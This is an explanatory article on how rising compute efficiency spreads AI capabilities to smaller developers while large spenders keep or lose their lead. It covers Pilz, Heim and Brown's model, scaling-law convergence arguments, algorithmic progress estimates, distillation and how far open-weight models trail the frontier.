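# Pilz, Heim and Brown on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities

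## How falling training costs spread AI capabilities and raise the frontier

Training an advanced AI model takes a large amount of computing power (compute), which costs money. The same money buys a better model each year because chip makers sell more compute per dollar and researchers find training methods that need less of it. Compute efficiency, short for "compute investment efficiency", is how much model performance developers get for a given amount spent on training compute.

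When compute efficiency rises, a university group or a small company can train a model that only a rich company could afford a few years earlier. The rich company can also train a better model on the same budget, so it is not obvious whether falling costs help others catch up or leave the leaders just as far ahead. The answer matters to firms in the AI market and to governments, which want to know who will first be able to build a dangerous model and how soon many others will be able to do the same.

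Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown built a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025) and concluded that capabilities spread while the largest spenders can stay ahead. They posted the paper as a preprint in November 2023 and revised it in February 2024. A shorter version, published on 11 April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major academic AI conference, omits the formal model and most of the discussion of limitations, which are in the preprint. The conference version lists Pilz at Georgetown University, Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and Brown as an independent researcher. Heim and Pilz also summarised the argument for general readers in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post on GovAI's blog, where posts represent their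 writers' views and not GovAI's.

The argument soon entered the debate on regulation. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) used it both to defend regulating AI through compute and to explain the limits of that approach. Pilz is among the 19 authors, who come from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI. Sastry and four others list OpenAI as an affiliation. The authors state on the first page that no author necessarily agrees with every claim and that their employers do not endorse the paper.

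### An idea from research on data

Pilz, Heim and Brown took the core of their model from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which they credit with first introducing many of their ideas. In that paper, Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe asked what would happen if machine learning systems needed fewer examples to learn from. They found only partly correct the intuitive view that data-rich companies would lose their protection because newcomers could manage without huge datasets.

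They write performance as a function f(d) of the quantity of data d. They assume that more data always raises performance, but that beyond some point each further example adds less than the one before. A gain in data efficiency changes this function. It may have the same effect as giving every actor a fixed amount of extra data, f(d + c), which fits the case where a developer reuses what a model has learned from another task. Or it may have the effect of multiplying the data each actor holds, f(a·d) with a greater than 1, which fits better sensors or better-chosen examples. In general, the new function is f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d.

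Whichever form applies, a developer needs less data to reach a given level of performance, which Tucker and colleagues call the access effect. The developer also gets more performance from the data it already has, which they call the performance effect.

The form of a gain in data efficiency does affect the gap between actors. Suppose a company has a million examples and a start-up has ten thousand. Giving each the equivalent of 90,000 more examples would cut the company's advantage from a hundredfold to about elevenfold, while doubling the value of every example would leave it at a hundredfold. The start-up stays behind in both cases. Tucker and colleagues point out that better data efficiency doesn't change the ranking of actors as long as they all have the same algorithms and keep the datasets they started with.

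They add that equal performance gains may not be worth the same to everyone. For example, a 5% rise in user engagement brings more revenue to a company with more users. They leave open the net effect on misuse, since cheaper access gives new tools to both malicious actors and defenders.

### Training compute, performance and capability

A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure its errors and adjust the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It grows with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according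 to the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish between performance, which this compute improves directly, and the capabilities that result. They use "performance" to mean a directly measured property of a model, such as its error when predicting the next word of unseen text. A capability is a kind of real task that the model can do. For instance, a language model that gets good enough at predicting words may become able to solve coding problems.

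Performance follows compute quite closely. In language, speech, protein structure and other fields, researchers have found scaling laws, under which error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. The link between performance and capability is looser. Sastry and colleagues report that success at a particular task can jump suddenly as models grow. They also give the main objection, that part of the jump comes from the scoring. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, scores show no improvement until the model gets the sum exactly right. Either way, developers can use a scaling law to forecast a model's error, but not which capabilities it will have.

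The model therefore has performance on its vertical axis, and a capability appears when performance passes some threshold. Performance depends mainly, but not entirely, on compute. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are a hard engineering problem, so a developer with plenty of chips but few skilled researchers may still produce a poor AI model. Developers also need enough training data.

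### Why the cost of a given model falls

The paper's leading example is image classification. The lowest cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell more than 200-fold, from $1,112.6 in 2017 to $4.6 in 2021, according to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. Pilz and colleagues also cite OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

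A fall in the dollar cost of training reflects several changes at once. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), examined a public contest with almost the same ImageNet target, 92.9% "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. Contestants cut the training cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Better algorithms had reduced the operations needed for that target only about tenfold. Better chips, cheaper cloud services and programmers who kept the chips busier also contributed. The $12.60 was the cost for the most skilled entrant, and an ordinary team would have paid more.

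Pilz and colleagues group the causes under two headings. The first is hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. They cite Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which Heim wrote in 2023 with Marius Hobbhahn and Aydos, for the figure that price performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021 for the graphics processors used in machine learning. Specialisation brought further gains. The same study estimates, from limited data, that chips with dedicated circuits for 16-bit numbers run roughly ten times faster in that format than in the older 32-bit one.

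The other heading is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a given number of training operations yields. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 well-known image models and found that by 2019 a developer needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, their baseline, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a faster pace, a halving every nine months. Pilz and colleagues cite both estimates.

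The nine-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Heim and Pilz attach it to the 93% accuracy level in their summary, but Erdil and Besiroglu did not measure progress at a fixed level. They estimated the rate from a statistical model fitted to the accuracy of many published classifiers, with separate terms for compute, data and the passage of time. They avoided a fixed target because the choice of target affects how fast progress appears. Old algorithms need only slightly more compute to reach an easy target, so progress looks slow, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes progress look enormous. They calculate that the choice of target can change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by about a factor of ten.

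Taken at face value, a doubling every two years in hardware is a gain of about 1.4 times a year, and halving compute needs every nine months is a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Since the gains multiply, compute efficiency in image recognition would have risen about 3.6 times a year.

### From dollars to performance

The formal model links three quantities: the investment i, in dollars; the compute budget b, in operations; and the performance p of the finished model. Hardware price performance turns the investment into a compute budget:

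b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency turns the compute budget into performance:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the first function inside the second gives compute efficiency, which runs directly from dollars to performance:

p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Prices from early 2024 give a rough estimate of the first step. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, that a developer achieves 30% of this in practice, and that an hour on the chip costs about $5.60. A dollar then buys about 1.9 × 10^17 operations, and $100 million buys about 1.9 × 10^25, close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4. For the second step, researchers use scaling laws instead. They often account for better algorithms by using "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a base year.

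As hardware and algorithms improve, f_c rises, so the same investment i yields higher performance p. Pilz and colleagues plot performance against investment at two dates, and the later curve lies above and to the left of the earlier one.

The later curve is further left because the investment needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls over time. This is the access effect. The later curve is also higher because a given investment produces a better model over time, which is the performance effect.

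An advance in chips or algorithms that everyone can use always produces both effects, because both describe the same movement of the curve. Suppose efficiency rises fourfold. An actor with $25 million can now train what used to cost $100 million, and an actor with $100 million can train what used to cost $400 million. This is the multiplying kind of gain from Tucker and colleagues' analysis, and it leaves the ratio between the two actors' effective budgets at four to one.

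The two shifts can differ in size, however. A fourfold gain cuts the cost of any given model to a quarter, whatever the curve's slope. The same gain improves performance more where the curve is steeper, and hardly at all where it is flat, such as near a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues say that their curves are conceptual and that they make no empirical claim about the slope, so their framework gives the direction of both effects but not the size of the performance effect.

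### Three actors and Capability X

To show what the two effects mean for different actors, Pilz and colleagues follow three of them:

- A large compute investor spends heavily on training in order to advance the frontier, the highest level of AI performance reached by anyone at the time.
- A secondary actor can invest significantly in training but does not try to advance the frontier. Examples are a large company that adds AI tools to its products, or a smaller developer on a limited budget.
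- A compute-limited actor, such as an individual, an academic researcher or a small collaborative project, can afford very little compute.

They then imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first, nobody can reach that level. As efficiency rises, the large compute investor gets there first, while the other two actors have better models that still fall short. Further efficiency gains take the secondary actor past the threshold and later the compute-limited actor, by which time the first two are well beyond it.

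Heim and Pilz add a more demanding Capability Y in their summary. In their illustration, both capabilities are dangerous, and the large compute investor already has Y when the secondary actor reaches X. A smaller developer that matches last year's best model has therefore gained new capabilities without necessarily getting closer to the frontier.

The story depends on three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, all actors have equal access to efficiency improvements, and each actor has only the capabilities of the models it trains itself.

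Pilz and colleagues do not believe that any of these assumptions holds exactly. The largest budgets have grown. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Leading companies can also keep better chips and algorithms to themselves, which would put the rest on a lower curve. The third assumption, by contrast, understates how widely capabilities spread, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and use capabilities that they could never have paid to create.

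### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that all three assumptions hold, Capability X initially costs $1 billion to train, and compute efficiency rises fourfold a year. These numbers are invented but realistic. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives a rise in compute efficiency of roughly 4.5-fold a year.

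After t years, X costs $1 billion divided by 4^t. An actor with a fixed budget B can afford it once the price has fallen to B, which happens after

t = log(1 billion / B) / log 4

years. Give the large compute investor $100 million, the secondary actor $1 million and the compute-limited actor $10,000. They reach X after about 1.7, 5.0 and 8.3 years. The table gives each actor's effective budget at those moments, meaning what its training run would have cost at the starting level of efficiency.

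| Years from start | Gain in efficiency | Large compute investor ($100 million) | Secondary actor ($1 million) | Compute-limited actor ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 1.7 | 10× | $1 billion (reaches X) | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 5.0 | 1,000× | $100 billion | $1 billion (reaches X) | $10 million |
| 8.3 | 100,000× | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion (reaches X) |

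The cost of training Capability X falls by a factor of 100,000 in a little over eight years, so a capability that no one could afford at first eventually costs an individual $10,000 to train. Each actor still has a hundred times the effective budget of the next one down. When the secondary actor gets X, the large compute investor is training models with a hundred times the effective compute that X requires. If Capability Y requires ten times as much effective compute as X, the large compute investor has already had it since about year 3.3.

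The wait between one actor and the next is the same at each step, about 3.3 years. It does not depend on how expensive X was to begin with. It depends on the ratio between the two budgets and on the yearly gain in efficiency:

wait = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly gain)

A more expensive capability arrives later for everybody, but the delay between the richer actor reaching it and the poorer one following stays the same. Faster progress in chips or algorithms shortens that delay and also lets the first actor reach the capability sooner.

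The wait is quite sensitive to how fast compute needs fall. Pilz and colleagues cite historical figures in which hardware price performance doubles every two years and compute needs halve every nine months. At those rates, a developer with a hundredth of another's budget waits about 3.6 years to match the larger one's capabilities. With Hernandez and Brown's slower halving time of 16 months, the wait is 5.3 years. At the two ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's confidence interval, 4 months and 25 months, it is 1.9 years and 6.8 years.

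## When the largest spenders keep their lead and when others catch up

The waits calculated above measure a leader's advantage in years. They don't show how much better the leader's model is during that time, or whether the difference is worth anything.

If performance always rises with spending, and all developers have the same chips and algorithms, then whoever spends more has the better model. The size of the lead is f_c at the larger budget minus f_c at the smaller one, so it depends on how steeply the curve rises between the two.

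Pilz and colleagues conclude that large compute investors keep an advantage as long as they can get more value from better performance. Whether they can do so depends on the task and the market.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Since the early 2000s, software has correctly read more than 99% of the handwritten digits in a standard test set. A company that spent a thousand times more today could hardly improve on that. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up.

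Some ceilings are technical, because a model may have extracted everything about a task that its design and a fixed set of training data allow. Hestness and colleagues, whom Pilz and colleagues cite, found this only in a simplified experiment and thought that most applications were still far from it. Practical ceilings are probably more common. If a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed list of commands, recognising rare words better doesn't make it more useful.

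Diminishing returns can have a similar effect even without a ceiling. If each further dollar buys less performance than the one before, the leader's extra spending buys a smaller and smaller lead. Pilz and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it became the basis of the main objection to their conclusion.

### When a small lead is worth a lot

A language model trained on very little compute struggles to write a coherent sentence. With more compute, it becomes good enough for a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues note that most thresholds of this kind are gradual, with fast but continuous improvement. Even so, the largest spenders face little or no competition in a new capability until it spreads beyond them.

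In zero-sum competition, all the value comes from beating an opponent. A trading firm with slightly faster algorithms can take a profit before its rivals do, and a lawyer only needs a better argument than the other side's. Leaders may keep winning such contests with a very small performance advantage, so diminishing returns do little to help followers.

Leaders may also keep their customers after their technical advantage has shrunk. Google built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which made switching to a rival less convenient. Early profits can help a company achieve economies of scale or fund tactics that shut out smaller competitors. These winner-take-all effects protect a company's market share rather than its model's lead in performance, so continued dominance is weak evidence that nobody else can match its models.

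Smaller companies can respond by specialising. In 2023, several had models that scored well below GPT-4 on general tests but beat it in a niche such as finance or coding assistance.

### Budgets that grow fastest at the top

The basic model understates the leaders' advantage because it holds every actor's spending constant. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among large compute investors. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, about twenty times what it had spent on GPT-3 three years earlier.

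The gap in compute spending between companies is now wide. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Spending seems to matter most at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute progress there mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. Better techniques had their largest effects below the frontier, where they let developers fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. Mertens and colleagues doubt that any company can stay in front without rapidly expanding compute.

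Nobody knows how long budgets can keep growing like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million today and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If these investments don't bring in revenue, companies may cut spending sharply, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

### The case for convergence

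Even if leaders' budgets do keep growing exponentially, their lead may shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer whose spending rises every year with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. They use a standard scaling law for language models:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here L is the loss, or prediction error, and C is effective compute. L0 is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. With their value of α, 0.155, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times as much compute.

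Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year (g_h) and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold (g_a). The leader also raises its investment about 3.6-fold a year (g_i). The follower's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's fourteenfold. If both start with C0, the difference between their losses after t years is

gap = A·(g_h·g_a)^(−αt)·C0^(−α) − A·(g_h·g_a·g_i)^(−αt)·C0^(−α)

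The gap is zero at the start and widens as the leader pulls ahead. But both terms are shrinking towards zero, and the leader's soon has little left to lose. From then on, the follower's loss falls faster than the leader's. The gap peaks after

t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

years, which comes to about 3.3. At that point the leader is spending roughly 70 times as much as the follower, and the gap is about 0.20. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much and the gap is about 0.09.

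The model counts time from when the follower's budget was enough to train a leading AI system. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the model puts the largest advantage over a developer with that budget in the early to mid-2020s. Lynch told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that "you can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

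The time until the gap peaks depends heavily on the scaling exponent α. With an older scaling law's exponent of 0.057, the formula gives a peak after about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten). Changes in investment over time matter less. In their model, halting the growth in spending after five years barely changes the gap, because the leader's returns have already diminished greatly by then.

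The gap in loss also remains detectable as it shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of human text an ideal observer would need to be 95% sure which of two models predicts it better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. That is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years, so the observer could still tell the two models apart within a few sentences.

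Pilz, Heim and Brown's evidence from real models is mixed. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models in a fixed, low price range have drawn much closer to the best models overall, but those prices are for using a model. To compare training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in. The gap then looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

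Gundlach and colleagues' argument assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text, which contains a limited set of abilities to master. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts and can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation, since developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

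Small differences in average loss can also hide large differences in capability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns to add correctly barely lowers its average loss. In adversarial settings, an opponent can seek out the situations that the weaker model handles badly, so a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, at least until both approach perfect play.

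### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues at MIT generalised the argument and found that it holds for some measures of performance and fails for others. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write performance as a function P(C) that never falls as effective compute rises. The follower's compute grows by a factor a every year and the leader's by a larger factor b. A measure is "meek" if

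P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0)

approaches zero over time for all such growth rates and every starting point. Otherwise they call it "mighty".

On any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, the leader's advantage eventually shrinks. Both developers' scores rise towards the same limit, and although the leader gets close to it much sooner, it then has little room to improve while the other developer catches up. Loss works the same way, except that it falls towards a lower limit, L0.

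If the performance measure has no upper limit and grows regularly enough (its slope against log log C must eventually only rise or only fall), the gap closes if and only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. A measure equal to log log C already grows extremely slowly, rising by the same amount each time compute is squared, for example from 10^10 to 10^20 operations and then from 10^20 to 10^40. Even on this measure, the gap settles at a constant, log(log b / log a), instead of closing. If the measure rises with log C, the gap grows by the same amount every year, and if it rises with a power of C, the gap grows exponentially.

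But the same skill can often be measured in both ways. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between expensive and cheap agents. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure, and keeps benefiting from a larger model.

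Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how the two measures are connected. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps, ten times as many.

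Real models deviate somewhat from this pattern. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and had them look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested without step-by-step reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer. Models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones, but models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

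Under the formula, task length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length therefore rises as a power of compute.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months. A developer without the leader's growing investment would make the same progress at 55% of the speed.

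With the authors' published constants, the leader's advantage in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in autumn 2026 and falls below three points by 2033. By then, the leader's time horizon is about 14,000 hours and the follower's is 67. The authors call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts, and a trend extended that far deserves little trust as a prediction. The curves do show that the gap in success rate can nearly close while the gap in time horizon remains very large.

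Chess is an older example. In the paper's rating model, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, so a player three times as strong as the opponent wins three games in four. Studies of several board games, including chess, found that strength grows as a power of compute, so engines may keep getting stronger for a very long time. But the chance of beating a human can't go above 100%, and a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion. A supercomputer therefore adds nothing for someone who only needs to beat humans, though the stronger program still has the edge against another engine unless both play so well that their games end in draws.

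Ratings of chatbots come from similar contests, in which people choose the better of two answers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked fell by 53% on the LM Arena leaderboard, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind, gaining an extra 4.8 points at their next release for every additional ten points they trailed by.

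Raman and colleagues show that diminishing returns can produce this pattern if the developers who are behind keep directing enough improvement at their weak points. They don't claim that it must happen, since developers' investments may diverge. Their figures compare positions in a ranking, and the company in tenth place may be spending far more in 2026 than the tenth-place company did in 2024, so the figures don't establish whether the pattern holds for a developer on a fixed budget.

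### One race on several measures

A single example can show both convergence and divergence. Suppose a follower's effective compute grows fourfold a year, entirely from better chips and algorithms. The leader starts with 100 times as much and also triples its spending every year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. As before, α = 0.155, and the follower's reducible loss starts at 1.

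| Years from start | Leader's compute relative to follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap in loss | Follower's wait to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.3 years |
| 5 | about 24,000 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 7.3 years |
| 10 | about 5.9 million | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 11.2 years |

The gap in loss between the two developers falls by almost four-fifths in ten years, although the leader's advantage in compute grows about 59,000-fold. Comparing the same two developers can therefore support either the view that small developers will catch up or the view that the largest spenders will dominate, depending on whether one looks at loss or compute.

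In relative terms, the leader's advantage grows. The follower's reducible loss is twice the leader's at the start, nearly five times at year five and eleven times at year ten. If errors on each step of a task fall in proportion to reducible loss, the leader's model can complete tasks twice as long as the follower's at the start and eleven times as long at year ten.

The follower's wait also grows, whereas with constant budgets it stayed at 3.3 years for every capability. Here the follower waits 3.3 years to match the leader's first model and 11.2 years to match the one the leader trains in year ten. The follower still eventually reaches any capability with a fixed threshold, but the later the leader discovers it, the longer the leader has it to itself.

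## How quickly capabilities have reached smaller developers and users

The waits calculated so far apply to people who train their own models, which few users of AI do. Most either download a model someone else trained and run it themselves, or pay to use a model that runs on a company's computers. Both cost far less than training, so a capability can reach the public years before an ordinary person could afford to train a model that has it.

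The access effect is only about the cost of training, while the often-quoted finding that open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier is about what people can run.

### How fast training gets cheaper

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware's compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year over the long run, almost the same as Epoch AI's recent figure for AI chips.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. If hardware also improves 1.5-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of another's budget would wait 4.2 years to match it at the low end of that range and 2.1 years at the high end.

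*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold. The researchers first combined the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score C. They then assumed that

C = k·log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their averages, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give the sixfold figure.

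Pilz, Heim and Brown could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which one they use. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. They also had too little data to check whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs.

Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude. The paper models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or researchers, and uncertainty about the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in its answer.

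### Larger gains at larger scale

In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, everyone gets the same efficiency gains. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that large training runs have probably gained far more from better algorithms than small runs have. They were trying to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

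They first took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the modern improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

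They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, the trend gives these gains:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
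| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain from algorithms may be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade. Algorithms alone would have increased the larger developer's advantage about 170-fold, whereas equal gains would have left it unchanged.

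The table also shows why past progress is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall. Most of the total reduction comes from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers. For a capability that an early Transformer already had at that scale, the same estimates imply only about a tenfold reduction.

The 3,360-fold figure is fragile because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had just 29 million parameters. They had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result a lot. They ran no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out the reasoning models that followed. They did directly measure the Transformer's advantage growing with scale, though only in small models.

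### Proprietary methods and what others can copy

Companies also keep some methods secret. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

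All ten major developers appeared to use compute more efficiently than small developers did. The estimated advantage ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft. If compute efficiency rises 4.5-fold a year, a small developer with the same budget would need about six months to close the smallest gap and 2.7 years to close the largest. But the estimates for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that these companies may have had no advantage. Efficiency also varied more than 40-fold between models from the same company, so secret methods don't reliably make a company's models efficient.

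In the same data, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. This seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains at small scale were modest. One likely reason is that Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and help from stronger "teacher" models as part of a developer's efficiency, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes to a model's design. If so, some of the smaller developers' progress came from the work of larger ones.

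In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho considered whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods of its own, copying theirs or training on their models' outputs.

Richer companies probably have an advantage in inventing better methods, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. AI companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

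Developers can copy new capabilities quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some using several times less training compute. But richer companies also copy methods, and anyone who copies a method still needs time to train a new model with it.

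Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, helps the poorer company most. About 4 billion tokens of training data were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude, a technique called distillation. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. He thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for a model with broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Savings can be larger for a narrow skill. A leading company can prevent others from distilling its best models by keeping them private.

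### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 5 to 22 months. Its newer estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a similar comparison.

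| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
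| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Index of hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The four-month estimate uses a lenient test. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. The open-weight model only had to score higher in 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the test required it to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

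The gap in points suggests a similar figure. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

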